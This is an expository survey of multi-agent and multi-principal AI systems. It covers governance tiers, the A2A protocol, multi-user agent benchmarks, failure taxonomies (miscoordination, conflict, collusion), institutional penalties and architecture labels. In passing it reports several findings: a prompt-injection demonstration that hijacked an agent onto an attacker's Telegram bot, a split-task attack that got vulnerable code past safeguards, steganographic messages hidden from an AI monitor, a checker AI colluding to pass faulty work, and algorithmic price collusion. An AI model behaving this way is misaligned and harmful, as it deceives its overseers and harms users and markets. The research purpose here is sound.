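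A company can leave the first tier without intending to. If it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. An agent can also end up outside the environment its owner prepared. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent create a new chat connection, after which the agent accepted messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

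The tiers predict who can impose a remedy, which a payoff table can't show. Suppose a firm gives its agents a shared daily allowance for a paid online service. Each agent gets more of its own work done by using the service freely, so the allowance runs out early and all the agents stall. The firm can solve the problem by giving each agent a quota. Now suppose several firms' agents draw water from one reservoir. The payoffs could be the same, but a firm that restrained its own agents would leave more water for the others. The firms need a common quota and some way to enforce it.

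Mistakes are also harder to undo between organisations. In an example from the report, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. If the seller were another department, the company could cancel the order. An outside seller may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer must use the marketplace's dispute process.

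An open environment may have no such process. Reid and colleagues compare identifying agents with identifying websites, which became much easier once an organisation called Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates. No widely trusted body does the same for agents, and no single company can create one that everyone will accept.

The Australian industry department's summary of the report by Reid and colleagues goes further, saying that the available controls, and who can apply them, depend entirely on how much governance the agents share. Shared governance is a good guide to who can apply controls, but not to who wants to. If pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the firms that own them profit, so each firm has little reason to monitor its own agents for this, even though it could. The full report addresses this by recommending that the marketplace's rules make such monitoring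 compulsory.

### What the tiers leave out

Principals in the same tier can have interests that agree or conflict. Contributors to an open-source project and sellers on Amazon both come under federated governance, but the contributors mostly want the same software to work, while the sellers compete for customers. Reid and colleagues therefore divide the federated tier by whether the organisations' interests are cooperative or divergent and by whether the members or a mediator sets the rules.

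They make no such division for singular governance. They list mixed motives as a risk factor only at the federated tier, and their conclusion treats strategic failures as having no counterpart inside one organisation. Yet their own example of a strategic failure, the shared allowance, occurs within one organisation. So does another such failure, the conflict between retail agents in the 2025 report.

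A single organisation can have agents with conflicting goals and also have the authority to change those goals. Saying so resolves the contradiction more simply than counting the retailer's departments as separate organisations. The 2026 report allows that count, since "organisation" there can mean a whole business, a division or even a team. But the head of the retailer can still overrule both departments, which is what singular governance is supposed to mean.

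The report also assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so it does not analyse two private travellers' assistants competing for a hotel room. It leaves out people who knowingly break the rules they agreed to. Such rule-breaking matters to a classification by interests, because a principal has more reason to order its agent to cheat when its interests strongly conflict with another's.

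### Does A2A assume one principal?

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one agent find another, give it a task and receive the result. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools. Qian and colleagues claim that both protocols assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent involved, and they present MPAC as a way to handle cases with more than one principal.

A2A's own documents don't support the claim in this form. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a standard for "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems", which may come from different vendors. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, the introduction to the project's code, mentions agents built by different companies and running on separate servers. These descriptions don't establish that the agents have different owners, because one firm could buy agents from several vendors.

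The word "opaque" is better evidence. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent that uses A2A cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds that this secrecy helps protect data and intellectual property, and that the protocol supports checks on identity and permissions. A firm that owned and fully trusted both agents would have much less need for this protection, so A2A seems to allow for separate owners who don't fully trust each other.

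A narrower version of the claim is better supported. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide lists four things that A2A standardises: tasks, messages, the finished products of tasks, and cards that describe agents. Suppose Maria's and Tom's assistants both use A2A to ask a hotel's agent for the last room. Each request can be a task, but nothing on this list is designed to record that the two tasks conflict or who has the right to decide between them. MPAC has separate messages for announcing a plan, reporting a conflict and recording who resolved it.

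The assistants could argue about the room in ordinary A2A messages, but they would need to agree on how to settle the argument. Qian and colleagues point out that giving each side an orchestrator doesn't solve this, because the two orchestrators would need someone to decide between them. A2A can connect agents with different principals, but the principals have to find their own way to settle disputes.

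### One agent with several principals

Several people can also share a single agent, as when a team uses one assistant to schedule its meetings. The users may disagree, though this isn't a multi-principal system in the strict sense. They have no separate agents to bargain for them, so the shared agent has to deal with any disagreement itself.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, which first appeared in April 2026, describes this as choosing the action that gives the highest weighted sum of the users' payoffs:

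w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first user's payoff and w₁ is its weight. The agent must also obey rules about whose orders take priority and who may see which information. The researchers fixed the weights and rules in advance, so their experiments test whether an agent can follow a given policy, not whether it can find a fair compromise.

They tested 26 models on three kinds of task:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the agent to continue it. The agent had to choose which instructions to follow, giving priority to users with more authority, and then carry them out.
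- **Confidential information.** The agent guarded something like a salary database, which a personnel director could consult and an engineer could not. Some users without permission claimed false authority or put pressure on the agent.
- **Meetings.** The agent had to find a time that suited everyone who needed to attend. In some versions, participants gave their full availability at the start, and in others the agent had to ask for it.

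Another language model played the users in the second and third tasks. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of the five models with the highest averages:

| | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.3** | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
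| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked confidential information, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to it. Even the best model failed to arrange a fifth of the meetings.

Disagreement between users made instructions harder to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the users' requests were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62. To separate this effect from the number of users, the researchers also tested four older models with only one user's request. This did not improve any model's score when the original requests were compatible. When they conflicted, keeping only a user with the highest authority raised Qwen3-30B's score by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 6, so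 disagreement was part of the problem for those two models. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7 points.

Models may also weigh users' wishes by criteria other than those in the prompt. In one test, the prompt gave the highest authority to the user with the most junior job title and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7 points lower than when titles and authority matched, which suggests that it still gave some weight to seniority. The other three models' scores did not clearly change.

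Meetings were harder to schedule with several users even when nobody's availability changed. When the researchers replaced the participants with one organiser, who answered questions from the same calendars, the four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63 to 94 percent when it had everyone's availability from the start. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty was keeping track of separate people. The simulated participants may account for some of the gap, because they negotiated while the organiser only read from the calendars. When the researchers used a weaker model to play the participants, success fell by 3 to 28 points.

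## Failure modes in cooperative AI and risk taxonomies

Researchers who study the risks of multi-agent AI also ask whether the parties' interests agree, but combine this with other questions. Hammond and colleagues divide failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Others classify these risks by the number of people and AI systems involved, or by the mistakes that agents make about one another.

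### The two questions

Hammond and colleagues ask whether the agents' objectives are the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed. They also ask whether we want the agents to cooperate, as in a team, or to compete, as in a market. The answers give six combinations:

| Agents' objectives | We want cooperation | We want competition |
|---|---|---|
| **The same** | Miscoordination | Collusion |
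| **Different but overlapping** | Conflict | Collusion |
| **Completely opposed** | Excluded | Collusion |

They exclude the bottom left case because an agent can gain there only if others lose just as much. Cooperation could not make everyone better off, so a cooperation failure is impossible.

Collusion can take a different form in each row. The classic case is in the middle row, where firms compete for customers but would all profit from higher prices. In the top row, a developer might use one AI to look for faults in another's work. If both AIs want the work to pass, the checker may let the faults through. In the bottom row, two agents have nothing to gain by colluding with each other unless there is a third to collude against, as in poker.

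The second question is needed because the agents' payoffs alone don't show whether cooperation is good. Two petrol stations would both profit from keeping prices high, but their customers would pay more.

The table sorts settings by the agents' objectives, not their principals' interests, so the retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents fall in the middle row even though they have only one owner. Hammond and colleagues expect identical objectives mostly where one principal deploys several agents for a joint task, though separate principals' goals may also be close enough to treat as the same. They also expect agents that are well aligned with their users to show the same mixture of cooperation and competition as human society. But they don't cover how to align a single agent, so their taxonomy doesn't show when agents are well aligned with their users.

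### Miscoordination

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to act together in a way that achieves it. Since they agree on which outcome is best, we can measure how far they fall short of it.

One cause of failed cooperation is that good strategies may be incompatible, like keeping left and keeping right in the driving game. Two agents that perform perfectly in separate tests can therefore fail when they interact.

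Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-3.5, now several generations old. They trained one copy on US driving rules, which they took to require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require moving left. In simulation, an ambulance approached the two cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene, and each copy chose an action such as moving to the right lane. They counted a run as a failure if the cars' choices blocked the ambulance.

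| | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies without special training** | 2 (5%) | 40 |
| **One US-trained copy and one Indian-trained copy** | 31 (77.5%) | 40 |

The difference is much too large to be due to chance. But the researchers deliberately chose two clashing conventions, so the experiment shows how miscoordination can arise, not how common it is. They also note that the experiment left out complex sensors and continuous steering. Real cars could easily avoid this failure by checking which country they were in. A remedy is less obvious when two companies' agents have learned different habits that nobody has written down.

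Agents can also have trouble learning to coordinate. If several act at once and the result is bad, it may be unclear which agent's action caused it, and so what each agent should change.

### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning. It covers overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits, and even cases like two hunters who both settle for hares because neither trusts the other.

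A common cause of failure is that the best choice for each agent is bad for the group. AI can make this worse by removing practical limits on selfish behaviour. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Few people would spend an evening telephoning every restaurant, but an assistant could do it easily. If everyone had one, restaurants would fill up with reservations, most of which would be cancelled.

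As a more serious example, they cite a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. Arms races often leave every side paying for weapons without becoming safer, which would put them off the frontier. But a nation that escalates may gain at another's expense, so escalation is not the same as conflict in this sense.

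The two-car game shows a difficulty with the definition. When both cars take the autobahn, each gets 3. The other three outcomes give them 6 and 2, 2 and 6, or 0 and 0, and none of these is better for both cars. Among the four plain outcomes, then, both taking the autobahn is on the frontier and does not count as conflict. The answer changes if the cars can randomise:

| How the cars choose | Average payoff for each car |
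|---|---|
| Both always take the autobahn | 3 |
| Each separately takes the autobahn four times in five | 3.2 |
| One coin flip decides which car takes the autobahn and which the beachfront road | 4 |

With the shared coin, each car gets 6 half the time and 2 half the time, so both prefer it to a certain 3. Both taking the autobahn is now off the frontier and counts as conflict. To apply the definition, we therefore have to decide whether possible outcomes include random choices. Including them makes sense if the cars meet every day, since they could also take turns. It makes less sense if they meet once and can't share a coin, although even then separate random choices could give them an average of 3.2 each.

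The definition also leaves out some outcomes that most people would call conflict. If one charitable fund gives to the climate while the other spends its money locally, the first gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 5. No alternative gives the second fund as much, so this outcome is on the frontier and the exploitation of the first fund doesn't count as conflict. If a hostile agent threatens to publish Maria's private messages unless her assistant pays $100, and the assistant pays, the outcome may well be on the frontier too, because the money has only changed hands. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among their instances of conflict, but their definition fits threats that someone carries out better than threats that work.

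The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a short summary of the taxonomy, describes conflict as a failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". The full definition does not require differing goals to be the cause. If two agents with mixed motives agree on a deal that then fails because a message does not arrive, the outcome is conflict under the full definition but not under the summary's.

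### Collusion

Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Among people, it usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues drop some of these conditions for AI because a simple pricing program may have no intentions, existing laws may not cover what it does, and it may be hard to tell whether two programs are communicating.

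Pricing programs can learn to collude without being told to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which simulated sellers that learned only from their own past profits came to charge more than the competitive price. The sellers also learned to punish each other for undercutting and then return to the high price, which gave each of them a reason not to compete.

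The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often stations changed prices and how quickly they reacted to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

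In the 2020 version of the study, which Hammond and colleagues cite, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 percent at stations with local competitors but did not raise them at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. Reid and colleagues' figure of roughly 36 percent is for markets with two or three stations.

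These comparisons help to rule out the harmless explanation that the software raised margins only by predicting demand better. Better predictions should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose rival hadn't adopted the software, but margins rose only where the software could weaken competition.

Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Hammond and colleagues think it strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude, but *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates it as "weak positive". In July 2020, Assad and colleagues wrote that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms they named. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the field evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial", and also cites studies of Amazon and other markets. But it is easier to show that prices rose than to show how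 it happened. In a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub for the firms that use its product. They add that algorithms can easily monitor rivals when stations are required to publish their prices.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues separate the three failure modes from seven risk factors, which are conditions that can bring the failures about:

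| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | One agent knows something relevant that another doesn't | A buyer turns down a good used car because the seller could be lying |
| **Network effects** | Small changes spread through connected agents | A news story loses facts as one model after another rewrites it |
| **Selection pressures** | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Agents trained against rivals learn to deceive |
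| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop | Automated trading feeds a sudden market crash |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make believable promises, or they make believable threats | Two funds that would both gain from a deal can't rely on each other to keep it |
| **Emergent agency** | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Each agent carries out one innocent step in making a dangerous chemical |
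| **Multi-agent security** | Several agents create new openings for attack | An attacker splits a task between a strong, guarded model and a weak, unguarded one |

The risk factors are largely independent of the agents' incentives. Hammond and colleagues tested the example in the second row with 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 used the new version to answer the questions. Its accuracy gradually declined, although neither model had anything to gain from the errors. Hammond and colleagues list this case under risk factors without assigning it a failure mode.

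The last row of the table is based on an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024). The researchers asked single models for vulnerable code and got it less than 3 percent of the time. When they split the work between Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards broken, they succeeded 43 percent of the time. The attacker supplied the harmful goal, so neither model needed one of its own.

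The same factor, such as missing information, can lead to different failures. If one of two rescue robots knows that a bridge is down and has no time to warn the other, they may miscoordinate. If a buyer and a seller each hide how much they value a car, they may hold out for a better price and lose a deal that would have suited both. Factors can also combine. Missing information may start a dispute, feedback between the agents may escalate it, and a lack of trust may keep them from settling it.

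But "largely" matters, because we often need to know both the risk factor and whether the agents' goals agree to choose a remedy. The rescue robots would share what they know if they could, while the buyer and seller have reasons to hide it. A better communication channel would solve the robots' problem but might do little for the buyer and seller.

### Does greater capability help?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Agents with the same objective can achieve it more easily if they communicate better and predict one another better. Coordination remains difficult when agents can't use these skills, perhaps because they have only a fraction of a second or must keep data private. If their objectives differ, an agent can use the same skills to gain at another's expense.

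The two-car game illustrates the warning. Two cars that each take the beachfront road by mistake one time in five get an average of 3.2 each. If their developers fix the mistakes, both cars always take the autobahn and get 3, so they end up worse off even though each has become better at pursuing its own goal.

However, the ability to make and keep agreements would help the same cars, because they could take turns. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that AI could reduce conflict by searching for compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. Their warning is therefore most convincing for capabilities that help an agent get its way without helping it make reliable agreements.

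For collusion, they cite a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to hide a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 couldn't do this. Mixtral 8x7B got messages through undetected 16 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 percent and GPT-4 26 percent. More capable models were better at hiding messages even though their overseers had improved too. But the researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the results don't show whether the models would choose to do so on their own.

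The claim about miscoordination also depends on what "capability" means. In the driving experiment, the failure rate rose after each copy had learned more about the rules of one country. The training improved knowledge that helps among drivers who follow the same rules, but not the ability to deal with a driver who follows different ones.

### Counting people and AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, classify settings by how many human stakeholders delegate work and how many AI systems receive it. The number of humans comes first in each name:

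| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a person using a chatbot | Single/multi: a firm with a team of coding agents |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: colleagues sharing a scheduling assistant | Multi/multi: travellers whose assistants compete for a room |

This classification covers the shared assistant, which doesn't fit easily into Hammond and colleagues' table because there is only one agent to cooperate or compete. It also doesn't require deciding whether an AI system has objectives. Critch and Krueger deliberately treat humans as the ones with agency and describe what AI systems do as work that humans have delegated.

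Counting stakeholders or principals shows little about whether they agree, and the number of stakeholders may itself depend on agreement. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and internally aligned enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open how to tell when an institution qualifies. A company whose directors are fighting over its future might therefore count as several stakeholders, although Qian and colleagues would count it as one principal if the company still had authority over all its agents.

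Counting the people and AI systems in a setting helps us think about how it may change. Critch and Krueger argue that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they hadn't expected to succeed. They will have a financial incentive to sell copies, and rival groups will have a financial incentive to build their own systems. A single/single setting can thus become multi/multi without anyone planning it.

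### Mistakes about other agents

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that no agent can represent the world completely. Each relies on a simplified model of its surroundings, including the other agents, and pursues a measurable target that only approximates its real goal. Manheim describes five ways this can go wrong:

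| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental steering** | Agents' actions add up to an effect that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fishing fleets watch only their local stocks, and the whole population collapses |
| **Coordination failure** | Agents with compatible goals get in one another's way | Scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that they do less research |
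| **Adversarial optimisation** | An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model | Traders move a price to lure others into buying |
| **Input spoofing and filtering** | An opponent supplies false or selective evidence | A seller posts fake reviews |
| **Goal co-option** | An opponent takes control of something the victim relies on | A hacker changes an agent's reward |

The first two can happen even when agents share a goal. In one of Manheim's models, each agent controls its own variable and can't see the others'. Their shared payoff rises with the total up to a threshold, beyond which they make a loss. Suppose the threshold is 100. If three agents each choose 30, the total is 90 and they gain 90. If each tries to help more by choosing 40, the total is 120 and they lose 120. No agent could tell from its own variable that the total would pass the threshold.

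Manheim's other three modes involve an opponent, and they show the difference from Hammond and colleagues most clearly. For Manheim, a failure occurs when an agent's own results suffer because of what others do. A trader's loss to a trick therefore counts as a failure even if the trick only moves money from one person to another. That outcome may be on the Pareto frontier, in which case it isn't conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. But pricing agents that collude successfully don't fail in Manheim's sense, because they do well for themselves, regardless of the effect on their customers.

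Both taxonomies mention two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a biology textbook above $20 million in 2011. Manheim uses the case to illustrate accidental steering. Hammond and colleagues mention it in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, and call it amusing and harmless. Manheim's category seems to fit better, since neither seller was likely to profit from a price that nobody would pay.

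Hammond and colleagues find Manheim's approach helpful for some of their risk factors but not all. Manheim is also less optimistic about capability, arguing that more sophisticated agents are more likely to trigger these failures because their interactions are more complex and they push harder on imperfect targets. This need not contradict the claim that communication reduces miscoordination. In the threshold model, the agents would be safe if they could see the total and knew the limit, but they would be in more danger if they became better at raising their own variables without learning anything about the others.

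### Is miscoordination the only proper failure?

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) accept the three failure modes but argue that only miscoordination is a "proper failure". Miscoordinating agents don't achieve their objectives, and engineers can help them with shared standards and better error handling. By contrast, we should expect conflict and collusion from agents that maximise their own payoffs. Training them to behave better may not work if bad behaviour still increases their payoffs.

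Their solution is to change the payoffs. An institution monitors the agents, decides whether one has broken a rule, and imposes a penalty:

new payoff = original payoff − penalty

An agent does best by following a rule if the penalty for breaking it is larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so. In the two-car game, suppose each car is assigned a different road. The car on the beachfront road could gain 1 by switching to the autobahn, so any fine above 1 would keep it where it is. Pierucci and colleagues propose a public set of rules under which an agent moves between states such as "active", "warning", "fined" and "suspended", with ways to return to good standing.

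The argument is sound for collusion, where the agents get what they want and someone else is harmed. It is less convincing for conflict. Two funds that both give locally have each made their best choice, but they have failed by their own standards, because both would have preferred the outcome in which both give to the climate. Some conflicts also come from mistakes. If a buyer demands too low a price because it misjudges the seller, better information could save the deal even if the payoffs stay the same.

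*Institutional AI* also uses "miscoordination" in two senses. Where it draws on an earlier taxonomy of small-, medium- and large-scale risks, the word means locally rational behaviour that has harmful results overall. In the argument about proper failures, it means agents' failure to reach their objectives. The first sense describes the two funds quite well, but Hammond and colleagues would call the funds' problem conflict.

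Penalties are still a plausible remedy for both conflict and collusion, provided that an institution has the authority to impose them and can detect violations. The institution must also decide whether we want the agents to cooperate, because that determines which behaviour to punish. For example, it should fine a fund for breaking an agreement to cooperate but fine a petrol station for keeping one, even though the payoffs might look the same in both cases.

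### Classifying agents by their properties

An alternative is to study the agents instead of their situations. Relevant properties include how much an agent cares about others, how well it predicts them, whether it keeps promises even when doing so is to its disadvantage, whether it follows social norms, and how consistently it pursues a goal. Researchers would measure these properties separately and work out how each affects the results when agents interact.

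Simple games have several weaknesses as tests. A language model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its choices may change with the wording of the story. If it cooperates, it may be trustworthy, or it may have failed to detect that it could gain by defecting, in which case the cooperation could disappear in a more capable model. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This approach lets researchers examine a single property with many different tasks, which makes the property easier to separate from general reasoning ability and from the effects of wording. Some of those tasks can also look less like tests.

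Classifying agents this way would help developers, who can change an agent's properties more easily than the interests of the people it will meet. It could also explain why two agents behave differently when their payoffs are the same.

The main argument against relying only on a list of properties is that the same property can have opposite effects in different settings. For example, the ability to make binding promises adds little when two drivers only want to avoid a crash, but it would let two charitable funds escape a Prisoner's Dilemma and two petrol stations maintain a cartel. To judge whether this ability is desirable, we also need to know whose interests agree and whether we want the agents to cooperate.

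An agent's properties may also be less stable than the word "property" implies. An agent might keep its promises to copies of itself but not to other models, or cooperate in pairs but not in large groups. Researchers could also leave an important property off the list. To find out, they would need to use the agents' measured properties to predict what the group will do, then test the prediction by putting the agents in a shared situation.

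## Survey labels based on architecture

Surveys of language-model agents usually sort systems by architecture, meaning how the agents exchange messages and which ones make decisions. Many surveys also call systems cooperative, competitive or mixed. These words resemble game theory's classes, but they often describe how the agents treat one another, and agents that argue can still work for the same person.

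### What an engineer learns from each label

The labels "layered", "decentralised", "centralised" and "shared message pool" go back at least to an early survey, *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *DiLLS* (2026) and *InconLens* (2026), two papers on diagnosing faults in agent systems, use the same four labels, with "hierarchical" in place of "layered".

Most of the advantages and drawbacks below come from *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025). Those of the message pool come from *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which calls it a "blackboard".

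| Label | Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | One agent coordinates the others, which communicate mainly through it | The system is simple to build, and work is easy to allocate | If the coordinator fails, everything may stop |
| **Decentralised** | Agents message one another directly and make their own decisions | The system can keep going if some agents fail | Agents exchange many messages and may divide the work badly |
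| **Hierarchical** | Agents form layers, and those above delegate to those below | No single agent has to handle all the traffic | The system is more complex and slower to respond |
| **Shared message pool** | Agents post messages in one place and read the ones they need | Everyone works from the same information | The pool can become a bottleneck, and a false message can mislead everyone |

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes an architecture mathematically as a set of agents and a set of links between them. Counting the links explains some of the drawbacks. If ten agents can all message one another, they have 45 links, one for each pair, while a coordinator and nine workers have only nine. For 100 agents, the numbers are 4,950 and 99. A decentralised system can therefore put a lot of effort into messaging. In a centralised one, all 99 links end at the same agent,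 which may not keep up. A hierarchy of 100 agents also needs only 99 links and spreads them over several managers, but a message between two workers may have to pass up and down through several layers.

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) notes that most of the collaborative systems it cites have a central coordinator, or orchestrator, and according to *InconLens*, centralised systems are among the most widely used in practice. The orchestrator divides up the work, tracks the other agents' progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. Its messages also provide a short record of the whole job, which is useful for finding faults. Decentralised agents can run at the same time on separate devices, so they spend less time waiting for one another.

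*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the choice of topology, or pattern of connections, "the most consequential architectural decision". This is probably right for a firm building a team of coding agents, because the firm already knows what it wants, and the architecture affects how quickly it gets the result and what happens when an agent fails.

### One system under five labels

The architecture labels are less definite than they look. MetaGPT is a system that writes software using agents in roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. The agents follow a fixed procedure and exchange structured documents. The surveys above give it four different labels, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) adds a fifth:

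| Survey | Label for MetaGPT | Feature that fits the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Guo and colleagues** | Shared message pool | Agents post messages and subscribe to the ones relevant to their roles |
| **Tran and colleagues** | Decentralised | Agents with different expertise work together |
| **Yan and colleagues** | Team | Each agent specialises in one part of the job |
| **Qi and colleagues** | Hybrid | A central procedure guides agents that do their own parts independently |
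| **Bădică and colleagues** | Centralised | Manager agents oversee the workers |

All five labels are defensible, because an architecture label can describe at least three things: who can message whom, who decides what happens next, and where the agents keep their information. A system can be centralised in one of these respects and decentralised in another. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) uses "hybrid" for systems that combine central planning with local autonomy, which would cover many software teams. Tran and colleagues put ChatDev, another system that writes software, under both decentralised and hierarchical structures.

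The surveys agree much more about what MetaGPT's agents are trying to do. Tran et al., Yan et al. and Qi et al. all class MetaGPT as cooperative. At least in this case, the agents' shared goal is easier to identify than the way they are connected.

### Where the shared goal enters

Tran and colleagues write a shared goal into their definition of the problem. They call it vital that the agents collaborate, "sharing a common objective or set of objectives". They then describe the whole system with one equation, which in words is:

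output = S(collective goals, environment, input | agents, channels)

S is the system, and the channels are the ways its agents work together. A designer may divide the collective goals into a separate objective for each agent, as long as these objectives fit the goal of the whole system.

This suits a firm's coding team, whose output is a program the firm can test. It suits Maria's and Tom's hotel assistants less well. We could call their final bookings the system's output, but Maria and Tom each have their own goal, so we would have no overall goal to judge it by.

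Tran and colleagues do allow for conflict. They divide collaboration into cooperation, competition and "coopetition", a blend of the two. But their formulas don't separate cooperation from competition:

cooperation: O = o₁ ∪ o₂ ∪ … ∪ oₙ

competition: O = {oᵢ | oᵢ ≠ oⱼ for all i ≠ j}

Here O is the collective set of goals and oᵢ is the objective of agent i. The cooperation formula only gathers everyone's objectives into one set, which we could also do for two poker players. The competition formula requires every agent to have a different objective. A coding team in which one agent plans, another explores the files and a third edits them meets this requirement, even though the agents' objectives are fully compatible.

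In their text, Tran and colleagues describe competition more clearly, as a situation where agents' goals may conflict or resources are limited. They add that competition can still serve the collective goal, as in debate, so the system keeps its overall goal even when its agents compete.

### Three classifications of debate

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and criticise or revise them over several rounds. The agents may then agree on an answer, take a vote, or leave the decision to a judge, which is usually another language model.

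Tran and colleagues class debate as competition. Guo and colleagues put it in its own category, alongside cooperative and competitive communication. Yan and colleagues call it "cooperation through debate". The surveys disagree partly because they cover different systems, but even a single method can get different labels. Yan and colleagues' main example is a method by Du and colleagues, in which copies of a model discuss their answers until they reach a common one. Qi and colleagues use the same method as an example of competition.

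All these choices are reasonable if the categories describe how the agents interact. Debaters compete by attacking one another's arguments, but they also cooperate to improve a single answer. A separate category for debate avoids having to label it as either competition or cooperation.

Researchers also disagree about what a debate is. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies and compares three early definitions. Du and colleagues want the agents to reach a common answer, Chan and colleagues don't require them to agree, and Liang and colleagues have them argue "tit for tat" before a judge. For their review, Motger and colleagues counted a discussion as a debate only if the agents worked together on the same task. Some systems that met this condition still tell one debater to defend the correct answer and another the most plausible wrong one.

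A contest between agents can serve one person. Suppose Maria wants to know whether her lease lets her keep a dog. She has one agent argue that it does, another argue that it doesn't, and a third judge the debate. Maria gets a payoff of 1 if the verdict is correct, and each debater gets 1 if it wins.

| What the lease allows | Verdict | Maria | Debater for "yes" | Debater for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
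| **Dogs** | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dogs** | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **No dogs** | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **No dogs** | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The debaters' payoffs sum to 1 in every row, so their goals are opposed. If we give the four rows equal weight, Maria's payoff is uncorrelated with either debater's, so neither debater shares her preferences. But she is the only principal, and she doesn't mind who wins as long as the verdict is correct. She has set the agents against each other hoping that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one.

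Now suppose Maria's landlord insists that the lease forbids dogs, and each of them sends an agent to argue before an arbiter. The two agents could exchange the same messages as before, but they now act for two principals who want different verdicts. Any survey that classified the exchange by its style would put both cases in the same category.

One test of whether the principals' interests agree is whether anyone would object if the agents swapped sides. Motger and colleagues describe Courtroom-FND, a system for detecting fake news in which the prosecution and defence switch roles between rounds. Its user loses nothing and may get a fairer verdict. But an agent representing Maria in her dispute with the landlord would betray her if it switched to the landlord's side.

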